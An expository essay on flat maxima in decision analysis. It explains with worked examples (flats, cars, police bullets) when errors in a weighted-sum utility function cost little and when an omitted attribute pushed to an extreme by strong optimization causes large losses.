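# Flat maxima and extreme optima: when errors in a utility function are harmless and when they are disastrous

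## What are the two claims, and where do they seem to conflict?

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person would rather have. Decision analysts build one for a particular client and problem, then recommend the option with the highest number. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the name "decision analysis" to a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard and describe the field as mainly prescriptive, meaning that it aims more to improve decisions than to predict them. AI researchers use the same method. A designer specifies an objective, and a system searches for actions that score well on it.

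The function is unlikely to be exactly right in either setting. In an example from Smith and von Winterfeldt, a workable model of whether a firm should fund a research project may leave out some uncertainties and sources of value, and it will probably contain shortcuts that make it easier to build and solve. Decision analysts in the 1970s found that such errors often do very little harm, but some writers on AI argue that they can ruin the outcome.

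### Choosing among three flats

Most methods for comparing options that are good in some ways and bad in others rest on a weighted sum. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, lays out the steps. The analyst lists the attributes, which are the features of an option that matter to the person choosing, such as cost or safety. Next the analyst finds where each option stands on each attribute and turns those positions into scores. Each attribute then gets a weight, the number that says how much it counts in the total. In symbols,

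U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The option with the largest U wins.

Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats and cares about rent, commute and light. Scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is better, so a cheap flat scores high on rent. The tenant's weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for light.

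| Flat | Rent | Commute | Light | Total, tenant's weights | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 62 | 56.7 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 61 | 63.3 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 90 | 51 | 60 |

Flat A gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 62 and comes out just ahead of B.

The weights here are exchange rates, not measures of how important light or money is in general. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, a 1980 paper, states that weights must be proportional to the relative value of a one-unit change on each attribute's scale. For this tenant, one point of rent is worth two and a half points of light. If the rent scale from 0 to 100 covered a gap of 50 euros a month instead of 500, each point would be worth a tenth as much, and the weight on rent would have to shrink accordingly.

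Suppose a friend chooses for the tenant. The friend knows what the tenant cares about but not how much, and so weights everything equally. The tenant's own total is the true utility, the value an option has for the person for whom the choice is made. The friend's total is a proxy utility, an imperfect stand-in that the chooser maximizes in place of true utility. The three flats are the option set, all the options the chooser can select from.

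The friend takes flat B. The loss is the true utility of the best option minus that of the option chosen, here 62 − 61 = 1 point. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) expresses a loss as a share of the best option's utility, which here is 1.6%. That percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, so it may be fairer to divide the loss by the 11 points between the best and worst flats, which gives 9%. Even 9% is a modest loss for weights that put rent a third too low and light two-thirds too high.

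The attribute range, which will matter a good deal later, is the distance between the best and worst level of an attribute within the option set. Among the three flats it is 50 for rent, 40 for commute and 40 for light. The range depends on which options are available as well as on the attribute. Adding one flat without windows would increase the range for light from 40 to 90, though nothing about the tenant would have changed.

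### The two claims

The decision-analytic claim is that when someone chooses among a given set of options, the weights can be quite wrong and the chosen option will still be nearly as good as the best one. The friend's choice of flat B is a small example. This pattern is called a flat maximum, meaning an optimum around which sizeable errors in weights or decisions reduce true utility only slightly. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) gave a general account of it in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, and by 1978 McClelland could cite five studies, the oldest from 1938, in which the exact weights had mattered little.

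By contrast, the claim about strong optimizers is that a small omission from the objective can ruin the result. This is because a system that searches hard enough will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme value, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A neglected attribute is one that true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out. An extreme optimum is an optimum of the proxy at which some attribute is at one end of its range.

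We can also show this with the flats by adding a fourth. Suppose the friend forgets about light and adds up only 0.5 × rent + 0.3 × commute. Flat A scores 52, B scores 49 and C scores 33. The friend takes A, which is also the tenant's favourite, so the loss is zero. Then flat D comes on the market. It is much like A but a little cheaper, because it is a basement with no windows, and it scores 85 on rent, 40 on commute and 0 on light. Its proxy utility is 54.5, so the friend now takes D. Its true utility is also 54.5, against 62 for A, so the loss is 7.5 points. The friend has gained 2.5 points of utility on rent but lost 10 on light, which the proxy leaves out.

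A loss of 7.5 points means a gloomy flat, not a disaster. Because light has a weight of 0.2 and is scored from 0 to 100, forgetting it can never lose the tenant more than 20 points. A disaster requires an attribute that can fall much further. Neither the tenant nor the friend thought to list "the boiler does not leak carbon monoxide", since the boilers in flats A, B and C are all sound. The range of that attribute among the three flats is zero, so leaving it out does no harm. If the search widens to include a flat whose landlord keeps the rent down by never servicing the boiler, the same omission could do harm that far outweighs any saving on rent.

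### Three kinds of error

"A slightly wrong utility function" can mean several things, and people who argue about the two claims often run them together.

The mildest case is a function with the right attributes, the right form and the wrong weights. An analyst can easily get the weights wrong even when asking the client directly. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe a 1988 study by Weber and colleagues on choosing a job, in which "job security" received more weight after the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the person's own post. They also describe a 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues on pollution control. Some subjects weighed the cost of controls against pollution-related illnesses. Others weighed it against emission levels, using a model of how emissions translate into illness. The subjects consistently gave emissions more weight than their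 concern about illness could justify. Here emissions are what decision analysts call a "proxy attribute", an indirect measure of something more fundamental. The term is narrower than proxy utility, which covers the whole function that someone maximizes.

A function may instead omit an attribute entirely. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the example of a wish to get one's aged mother out of a burning building. An explosion would grant the wish, since she would no longer be inside. A human helper would never consider it, because people do not even think of plans whose results they would find appalling. This helps explain why omissions are hard to spot in advance. The omitted attributes tend to be the ones on which every option a person would normally think of is acceptable, like the boilers.

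Finally, the function may list every attribute but combine them in the wrong way. A weighted sum assumes that enough of one good thing always makes up for the lack of another. Suppose that, for this tenant, no rent is low enough to make up for a total lack of daylight. A product would then describe the tenant better than a sum, for instance U = (rent)^0.5 × (commute)^0.3 × (light)^0.2, where a zero on any attribute makes the total zero. For the original three flats, the choice between the two forms hardly matters. The product gives 59.2 for A, 59.7 for B and 46.0 for C, so a friend who uses the sum will take A, which is only about half a point worse than B. But a windowless room at almost no rent might score 100 on rent, 70 on commute and 0 on light. The sum would give it 71, well ahead of every other flat, while the product would give it 0.

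In 1973 David Seaver, then a graduate student, produced some early evidence on how errors of form compare with errors of weight. He simulated 1,000 options and computed their totals under several functional forms and several sets of weights. Stillwell and Edwards report these unpublished results and conclude that the choice of form made little difference, but that the choice of weights mattered a great deal once Seaver had discarded every option that some other option clearly beat. "Little difference" understates the effect of form, since among the 100 remaining options the totals from one pair of forms had a correlation of only about 0.5. Correlations are also an indirect guide, because they measure agreement over the whole list of options, and a chooser takes only the top one.

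### Why the claims seem to conflict

Leaving an attribute out of the proxy is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is one way to get a weight wrong. The two claims therefore can't be reconciled by saying that the decision analysts are right about weights and the writers on AI are right about omissions. Nor is an omission always the larger error. The friend who used equal weights got three weights wrong, by 0.33 in total, while the friend who forgot light got one weight wrong, by 0.2. Both then maximized a slightly wrong function, and the calculation is the same whether a person or a machine does the maximizing. The claims seem to conflict because the warning about strong optimizers looks exaggerated if errors of this size are harmless, and the reassuring findings of the 1970s look like luck if they are ruinous.

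A short derivation shows how both could be true. Write wᵢ for the true weights and vᵢ for the weights in the proxy, and call the two totals U and V. Let b be the option with the highest true utility and c the option with the highest proxy utility, which is the one the chooser takes. Then

loss = U(b) − U(c) = [V(b) − V(c)] + Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)(xᵢ(b) − xᵢ(c))

The bracket cannot be positive, because c has the highest V of all the options. In the sum that follows, no term can exceed the error in that weight times the range of that attribute, Rᵢ. So

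loss ≤ Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ| Rᵢ

For the friend with equal weights, the right-hand side of the inequality is 15 points, but the actual loss was 1. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the loss, and the bound is often high. We can infer very little about the loss from the size of the error in the function alone. The same error of 0.2 in one weight can cause a loss of at most 8 points when the attribute varies by 40, but up to 2,000 when it varies by 10,000. The bound also assumes that true utility is a weighted sum, so it doesn't limit the loss from using the wrong functional form.

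Four conditions probably determine how high that ceiling is and how close the loss comes to it.

One is the pattern of trade-offs between attributes. If a single flat is the cheapest, the nearest and the brightest, any set of positive weights will select it, so errors in the weights do no harm. McClelland objected to the claim that weights hardly matter, arguing that real decisions are seldom like this, because a decision is a problem only when people have to give up one good thing for another. Wrong weights can matter along the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Trade-offs also explain why a neglected attribute falls instead of drifting at random, as with Flat D, which was cheaper because it had no windows.

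Another is the range of each attribute, especially how far a neglected attribute can fall. Light can't fall below complete darkness, but other things people care about can fall far below their usual levels.

The strength of selection also matters. A friend who looks at three flats will probably not see the one with the lethal boiler, but a friend who looks at every flat in the country and keeps the one with the highest proxy score might well choose it. The simplest version of such a search is best-of-N selection, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising N makes the search stronger. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall.

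The last condition is the distribution of the errors, meaning how often the proxy is wrong and by how much. If the proxy overrates some flats by a few points and underrates others, and large mistakes are very rare, a flat with an outstanding proxy score is probably a good flat. With heavy-tailed errors, very large mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. A flat may then reach the top of a very long list almost entirely because of one enormous mistake, and it may be no better than a flat picked at random.

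## Why do wrong weights often cost so little?

The friend who weighted rent, commute and light equally lost only 1 point, though the bound allowed a loss of 15. Gaps like this are common, and they have three separate causes. First, options that score high under one set of weights tend to score high under another. Second, the loss near a smooth optimum grows with the square of the error, so a small error causes very little loss. Third, on a finite list, changing the weights doesn't change the choice until another option overtakes the best one, and at that point their totals are equal.

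### Different weights, similar totals

The oldest of these ideas comes from mental testing. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks studied weighted totals of many positively correlated test scores, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when two lists of numbers move exactly in step. According to Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, Wilks proved that the average correlation between two weighted totals of the same k attributes (here, test scores) falls short of 1 by an amount on the order of 1/k. If twenty scores all partly reflect the same ability, every weighted total strongly reflects it, while the differences between individual scores tend to cancel out.

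Einhorn and Hogarth applied the argument to decision making in 1975. They relied on an older formula for the squared correlation between an equally weighted total and a total with other weights, which in Newman's version comes to

R² = [1 + (k − 1)r] / [1 + (k − 1)r + C²(1 − r)]

Here r is the average correlation between the attributes, and C is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so C grows as the weights become more unequal. Newman tried weights that follow rank, so the top one of ten attributes counts ten times as much as the bottom one. Even if the ten attributes are uncorrelated (r = 0), R² is about 0.79, a correlation of 0.89. If r is 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.99.

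Newman went too far in concluding that any weights are as good as any others so long as no attributes correlate negatively. If all the true weight is on one of ten uncorrelated attributes, the same formula gives an R² of only 0.1. Wilks's result is about the average over many sets of weights, and it works well only when the attributes correlate positively.

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a lower limit on the correlation between an equally weighted total and a total with any set of non-negative weights. If each attribute is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each set of weights sums to 1, the covariance of two totals with weights v and w is ΣΣ vᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between attributes i and j. The correlation between the totals is this covariance divided by their standard deviations. Neither standard deviation can exceed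 1, because a weighted average of the attributes cannot vary more than the attributes themselves do, so when the covariance is positive, the correlation is at least as large. When the weights v are all equal, the covariance is a weighted average of the row averages in the correlation matrix, so it cannot be lower than the smallest row average.

Take a university that ranks applicants on three attributes with these invented correlations:

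| | Test score | Grades | References | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Grades | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| References | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 |

Whatever the right weights are, an equally weighted total has a correlation of at least 0.63 with the correctly weighted total. The correlation is usually much higher. It is 0.98 if the right weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.78 even if only references matter.

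If the totals are normally distributed, the correlation between them equals the average share of the possible gain over a random pick that a university gets by admitting the applicant with the highest proxy total. At a correlation of 0.98, it gives up 2% of that gain. But the correlation between the totals depends on how the attributes correlate with each other, so McClelland's objection about trade-offs applies here. When two attributes correlate at −0.9, the smallest row average is 0.05, and Hand's limit is almost useless.

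### What random weights did in practice

The psychologist Robyn Dawes came to the subject through research on expert judgement. Researchers had known since the 1950s that a weighted sum fitted to past cases usually predicts better than an experienced professional. More surprisingly, a weighted sum fitted to the professional's own judgements also beat the professional. Dawes had suggested that this was because the formula keeps the expert's sound principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom.

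Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, tested that explanation. An assistant replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each attribute should count. Each weight was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution, and the assistant built 10,000 such formulas for every task. On average they predicted about as well as the formulas based on experts, and Dawes wrote that he had been wrong about the earlier explanation.

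*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the results for the five tasks that Dawes and Corrigan had published in 1974. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen by some method other than optimization, such as intuition, random choice or setting them all equal. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formula based on judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, fresh cases | Best weights for the sample |
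|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the psychiatric task, 29 clinical psychologists predicted the later diagnoses of 861 patients from each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. In the grades task, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon judged the same 90 first-year graduate students in psychology, using ten measures that included aptitude tests and peer ratings. The faculty ratings were of 111 graduate students at Oregon. The formulas for that task used a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The judges were the committee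 that had admitted the students, but the committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 of those students. In the last task, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on their size, eccentricity and greyness.

Equal weights beat the judges in every data set, and in two they even beat weights fitted by regression. That second result isn't really evidence of a flat maximum, because ninety students are too few for fitting ten weights. The fitted formula picks up accidents of the sample, so its correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.57 on fresh cases. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per attribute to overtake equal ones. The one real-world task with plenty of data was the psychiatric one, with nearly 80 cases per attribute, and there the maximum was not especially flat. The fitted weights held up on fresh cases with a correlation of 0.46, which accounts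 for about 21% of the variation in diagnoses. Equal weights reached only 0.34, which accounts for about 12%.

The ellipse experiment illustrates an error in the form of the function. The experimenters computed each value by multiplying the three attributes in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the three attributes reached 0.97. Adding approximated multiplying well over the range of ellipses in the experiment.

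For all the formulas, experts had already chosen the attributes and knew which direction was better. The tenant's friend lost that advantage by forgetting about light. Dawes and Corrigan's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". One of Dawes's examples shows how much the choice of variables matters. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments, a formula with no fitted weights, had a correlation of 0.40 with happiness in the relationship. Neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor of happiness.

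### Small errors near a smooth optimum

Many decisions are about an amount, such as how much to spend or how long to wait. Suppose the best amount is d* and the value of choosing d is

value = 1 − (1 − d/d*)²

An error of 10% in d loses 1% of the value, an error of 20% loses 4%, and an error of 50% loses 25%. The loss grows with the square of the error, as it roughly does near any smooth peak. The slope at the peak is zero, so a small step away loses roughly half the curvature times the square of the step.

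Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found the same pattern in payments for honest forecasts. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster who states a probability q gets 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p maximizes the expected payment by stating p. Stating q instead lowers it by (q − p)², so the penalty for a small error is very small. For example, someone who believes 0.7 but says 0.8 gives up 0.01 from an expected payment of 0.79.

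*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) derives the corresponding result for prediction. If a standardized attribute should have a coefficient of β and someone uses a, the prediction explains (β − a)² less of the variation in the outcome. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 therefore reduces the explained variation by 1% of the total. Wainer also supposes that the true coefficients are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 and that an analyst replaces them all with 0.5. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the expected loss is 1/48 of the variation per attribute, or about 2%. (The paper gives 1/96 because it omits a division by the length of the interval.) With three such attributes, the expected loss is about 6%. There could hardly be more than three, since attributes with coefficients that large would soon explain more than 100% of the variation.

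How flat the top is depends on the units used to measure the error. If the value were 1 − 25(1 − d/d*)², the curve would be just as smooth, but an error of 20% would reduce the value to zero. Doses of a drug with a narrow safe range behave this way. The argument also requires the best amount to lie inside the permitted range. If value is still rising when d reaches a limit, the slope there isn't zero, and even small errors reduce the value in proportion to their size.

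### Choices change only where totals cross

None of this explains why the friend lost only a point when choosing among the three flats. Rent trades off against the other attributes, and the tenant's and the friend's totals hardly agree, with a correlation of −0.08 across the list. The options are also three separate flats, not points on a smooth curve.

To see why, suppose the friend knows that commute counts one and a half times as much as light and is unsure only about rent. Let t be the weight on rent, with the rest split between the other two. The totals of the two leading flats are then straight lines:

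A = 44 + 36t

B = 72 − 22t

Flat C never beats B. The lines for A and B cross at t = 0.483, where both flats are worth about 61.4. The tenant's true weight is 0.5, so a friend who chooses for the tenant loses nothing by using any weight above 0.483, which leads to A. With a lower weight the friend will choose B, which is only 1 point worse because the true weight is so close to the crossing.

If rent's true weight were 0.6, the friend would lose 6.8 points by choosing B, but would have to underestimate the weight by almost 0.12 to make that mistake. Small errors in a weight can only change the choice between options that are nearly tied, so a large loss requires a large error.

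On average, this again makes the loss grow with the square of the error. Suppose the true weight on rent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the friend always sets it 0.1 too low. The friend then picks the wrong flat one time in ten and loses 2.9 points on average when that happens, so the expected loss is 0.29 points. With an error of 0.05, mistakes are half as common and the average loss from each is half as large, so the expected loss falls to about 0.07 points.

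Von Winterfeldt and Edwards worked through a case of this kind from research on perception. A subject sees two objects, has to decide which is brighter, and gets one cent for a correct answer. The expected payoff of each answer is a linear function of the subject's probability that the first object is brighter, and the two lines cross at one half. Suppose the subject answers "the first" whenever that probability exceeds some cutoff p. If all probabilities are equally common over the experiment, the average payoff is ½ + p − p² cents. The best cutoff, one half, earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of one quarter looks like a serious misjudgement, but it earns 0.69 cents, only about 8% less. Even a subject who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses only 11%.

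Those percentages make the maximum look flatter than it is, because a subject who ignores the objects and tosses a coin still earns half a cent. Only a quarter of a cent depends on judgement, and the subject with the cutoff of one quarter loses a quarter of that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards knew of this problem and suggested measuring losses against what a careless subject would earn.

The 1973 report, which became a 1982 paper of the same title, initially treated flat maxima as bad news. Experimenters used payoffs to get subjects to respond in the best possible way, but the payoffs turned out to guide them only weakly. Decision theorists had already rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times", according to the report. It also suggested, more comfortingly, that flat maxima might explain how the world keeps going when so many people decide badly. But it added that a 1% loss matters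 a great deal when the stake is enormous, since flatness limits only the share that someone loses.

### Flatness as an advantage

Researchers studying how people make judgements had reason to complain of a "curse of insensitivity". If several models with different weights predict equally well, their accuracy can't show which of them describes how a person thinks. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, argue that the same fact helps people who build practical systems, because when accuracy hardly differs, they can choose the system that is cheapest to develop and easiest to use. Their examples are scoring systems for credit and for the risk of sudden infant death.

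Hand's evidence suggests that errors in the form of a model, like errors in its weights, often do little harm. For ten randomly selected data sets, Hand compared a simple linear method for sorting cases into classes with the best result in the literature. He measured how far each method reduced errors below those from always guessing the most common class. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the best reduction on nine of the ten sets and fell just short of that on the tenth. A small shortfall on this measure can still matter when each mistake does harm. On one set of image data, the linear method achieved 91% of the best reduction but misclassified 8.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the best method.

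### A ceiling that does not depend on the number of options

The three mechanisms usually keep the loss small. Even when they don't, the loss is never more than the sum, over all attributes, of the absolute error in each weight times that attribute's range.

The bound does not depend on the number of options. If every flat scores between 0 and 100 on each attribute, the friend with equal weights can lose at most 33.3 points, whether the list has three flats or three million. Adding a flat raises the bound only if it widens the range of scores on some attribute. An analyst with little time should therefore work on the weights with the largest product of error and range, which are not always the most uncertain ones.

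Rescaling the proxy's weights can tighten the bound. Multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change which option wins, so we can set the friend's weights to 0.3 each instead of a third each. Compared with the tenant's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the errors are then 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which lowers the bound from 33.3 points to 30.

The ceiling can't be lowered without knowing more about the flats, because two flats can reach it. Suppose one scores 100 on rent, 50 on commute and 0 on light, and the other scores 0, 50 and 100. Equal weights give both a total of 50, so the friend has no reason to prefer either. The tenant values the first at 65 and the second at 35, so choosing the second loses 30 points. Only the weights are wrong here, and no attribute is missing or unbounded. (If an attribute had no lowest level, its range would be infinite and there would be no ceiling.) The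 loss is large because each flat scores 100 on an attribute where the other scores 0, which is the kind of trade-off behind McClelland's objection.

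## When do weights matter even in ordinary decisions?

McClelland thought that most decisions involve trade-offs of this kind, and that the theorems in favour of equal weights came from work on prediction. A university predicting grades needs a formula that works for the whole list of applicants, so a high correlation across the list is a fair measure of success. It is a less suitable measure for a tenant, who needs only to find the best flat.

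### Why the options worth considering involve trade-offs

Any admissions committee can choose between an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 and one with 400 and 2.5. In McClelland's example, the hard cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. Scores and grades correlate positively across all applicants, but the committee need only consider those on the Pareto frontier, where higher scores always come with lower grades.

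Stillwell and Edwards illustrate this with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four attributes. Among all eight, every pair of attributes correlates positively. Four of the cars are worse than some other car on every attribute, and once the buyer crosses these off, one of the correlations is −0.89. Suppose the buyer's weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The best car scores 89, 85, 28 and 63, for a total of 78.7. With equal weights, the buyer would choose a car that scores 37, 77, 99 and 96, which is worth only 65.1 by the buyer's own weights. The loss is 17%, even though the two sets of totals for the four remaining cars correlate at 0.90.

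To find out how negative the correlations usually are, McClelland used a family of curves as models of the frontier. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1, and the options lie on

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

If a = 1, the frontier is a straight line, and every gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. As a increases, the curve bulges outwards and the trade-off becomes milder. At a = 8, one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so there is little left to decide. McClelland placed 5,000 random options along several of these curves and found correlations between the two attributes of −1.0 for a = 1, −0.93 for a = 2, −0.86 for a = 3 and −0.73 for a = 8. Correlations in two real cases were in the same range, at −0.87 between the quality and cheapness of cars and −0.98 between two properties of police ammunition.

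With more attributes, the correlations are less negative because a gain on one attribute can be offset by losses spread over several others. The average correlation among k attributes can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.14 for eight attributes. But among frontier options, the average tends to be close to that limit. When a school board in Massachusetts compared six ways of dividing a fixed budget among four subjects, the average correlation was −0.33, the lowest possible for four attributes.

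### What wrong weights cost on a circular frontier

McClelland calculated the share of the highest attainable utility that a chooser keeps, because negative correlations don't measure how much a chooser loses. The main example has a = 2, which makes the frontier a quarter circle. We can think of the two attributes as rent and light, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

| Weights used (rent, light) | Flat chosen (rent, light) | True utility | Share kept |
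|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.75 | 95% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 | 89% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.47 | 60% |

McClelland gives the figures for equal and reversed weights (rounding 89% up to 90%) and concludes that wrong weights can cause major losses. This report adds the row with weights of 1 and 0, for a friend who forgets about light. The friend takes the cheapest flat on the frontier, which is also the darkest, and the tenant still keeps 95% of the attainable utility. The loss can therefore be small even when an attribute is at its worst possible level. Here it is small because light has a low weight and even the best flat scores only 0.32 on it.

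The shares follow a simple rule. Treat the true weights w and the proxy weights v as arrows from the origin. Every flat on the circle is at a distance of 1 from the origin, so its true utility is the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and the flat. Utility is highest for the flat that lies in the same direction as w. Someone who uses v takes the flat in the direction of v instead, so

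share kept = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. For equal weights θ is 27°, and for reversed weights it is 53°. An error of 10° costs 1.5%, and an error of 20° costs 6%. The loss again grows with roughly the square of the error, so the circular frontier has a flat maximum too. The losses in McClelland's example are large because the errors are large.

The same example shows that correlations can exaggerate the damage. Among all the flats on the circle, equally weighted totals account for only 12.4% of the variation in true totals, and McClelland calls equal weighting in such a case a serious mistake. But the flat it leads to is worth 89% of the best one. The imaginary cars had a much higher correlation and a larger loss. (The percentages depend on where zero is, as before. The worst flat on the circle is still worth 0.25, and as a share of the distance between the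 best and worst flats, the loss from equal weights is 15%.)

Most of these results change when the trade-off becomes harsher or milder. Here are the shares kept for the same true weights on four frontiers:

| a | Trade-off | Equal weights | Reversed weights | Light ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Harsh | 71% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | Moderate | 89% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | Milder | 94% | 76% | 89% |
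| 8 | Very mild | 98% | 92% | 80% |

As the trade-off gets milder, wrong weights do less harm but ignoring light does more. With a harsh trade-off, the best flat is already almost completely dark, so a friend who forgets about light loses nothing. With a very mild one, the best flat scores 0.97 on rent and 0.83 on light, and the friend gives up all of that light to gain the last 0.03 on rent. Any reasonably large positive weight on light would have prevented this, so the results suggesting that equal weights are safe don't apply to a weight of zero. The general bound still limits the loss to 0.25 here.

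### Cars and ammunition

A real list of options has gaps, so the second-best option may be much worse than the best. Newman reanalysed ratings by the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had scored 24 cars on eleven attributes. The club's weights ranged from 20 points for fuel economy to 3 for manoeuvrability, and the highest possible score was 88. Cars with better fuel economy tended to score worse on acceleration, quietness and safety in a crash.

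The best car on the club's scale was a Volvo 164E, with 68 points. When Newman weighted all eleven attributes equally, a BMW 530i ranked first, though it scored 59 on the club's scale and tied for eighth place there. The nine-point loss is 13% of the Volvo's score, or 38% of the distance between the best and worst cars on the list.

The BMW led the Volvo by only 87 to 86 in the equally weighted totals, but the cars were nine points apart in true utility, as measured on the club's scale. A choice hardly matters only when the options are close in true utility, so a near tie under the proxy is not reassuring.

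The ammunition case comes from a 1976 study by Hammond and Adelman, who advised on the choice of handgun bullets for the Denver police. The city wanted a bullet that would stop a person from returning fire but was unlikely to kill. A panel of experts rated 80 bullets on both properties. According to McClelland, only three of the 80 can win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. With both attributes scaled so that 1 is the best level, they are:

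| Bullet | Stopping power | Low risk of death | Wins if the weight on stopping power is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| Middle | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Most powerful | 1 | 0 | above 0.54 |

Suppose the true weight on stopping power is 0.7. The most powerful bullet is then worth 0.7. Someone who uses equal weights would choose the middle bullet, which is worth 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.45, or 65% of the best. If only stopping power matters, the middle bullet is worth 28% of the best. Giving stopping power too much weight can do as much harm. If the true weight is 0.4 and someone uses 0.6, they would choose the most powerful bullet, which is then worth 64% of the best.

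A short list therefore does not make a decision robust. As the weight on stopping power rises beyond the point where the middle and most powerful bullets tie, the gap between them grows by 1.58 per unit of weight. The gap between the tenant's flats A and B grows by only 0.58 on the same scale. No bullet lies between the two, so a chooser can only switch completely from one to the other. On the circular frontier, where intermediate options are always available, a chooser who made the same error in the weights would keep 93% of the value.

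### Is it enough to rank the attributes correctly?

McClelland argues that if the weights are in the right order, further errors in them usually do little harm. The circular frontier shows why. If rent matters more than light, the true weights lie between 0° and 45° from the rent axis. Weights of two-thirds on rent and one-third on light lie at 27°, so they are off by at most 27° and keep at least 89% of the maximum utility. Equal weights can be off by 45°, which would keep only 71%. If the order is reversed, the chooser may keep nothing.

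Several formulas turn a ranking of n attributes into weights. They differ in how much they favour the top of the ranking:

| Formula | Weight of the attribute in place i | Weights for three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | proportional to n + 1 − i | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Rank reciprocal | proportional to 1/i | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 |
| Rank order centroid | (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + ... + 1/n) / n | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 |

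A friend who knows only that the tenant ranks rent above commute and commute above light would choose flat A using the reciprocal or centroid weights, and the tenant would lose nothing. With the rank sum weights, A and B have exactly the same total, 61.7, and choosing B would leave the tenant 1 point worse off.

Among all 24 cars in the club's ratings, Newman's rank sum weights also led to the Volvo, with no loss. But when Newman compared cars within price classes, rank sum weights led to an AMC Matador among the nine that cost under $5,000, while equal weights led to a Datsun 610. The Matador was worth 53 points to the club and the Datsun 58. So a correct ranking doesn't guarantee the best choice, even on a list where it usually helps.

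The guarantee also weakens as the number of attributes grows. If ten attributes trade off along a ten-dimensional version of the circular frontier, centroid weights in the correct order keep at least 71% of the attainable utility, compared with 89% for two attributes. With ten attributes, equal weights can keep as little as 32%.

Stillwell and Edwards tested rank-based weights on three real problems, in work that led to a 1981 paper with David Seaver. For 31 cars, totals from rank-based weights had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with totals from the full set of weights, compared with 0.73 for equal weights. For six hypothetical nuclear waste sites, the correlations were 0.99 for rank sum weights and 0.86 for equal weights. In the third problem, analysts had scored seven desegregation plans for Los Angeles schools on 144 measures. Rank-based weights again reproduced the totals more closely than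 equal weights did, but every method identified the same plan as best. Collecting weights was therefore unnecessary for choosing a plan, though nobody could have known this beforehand.

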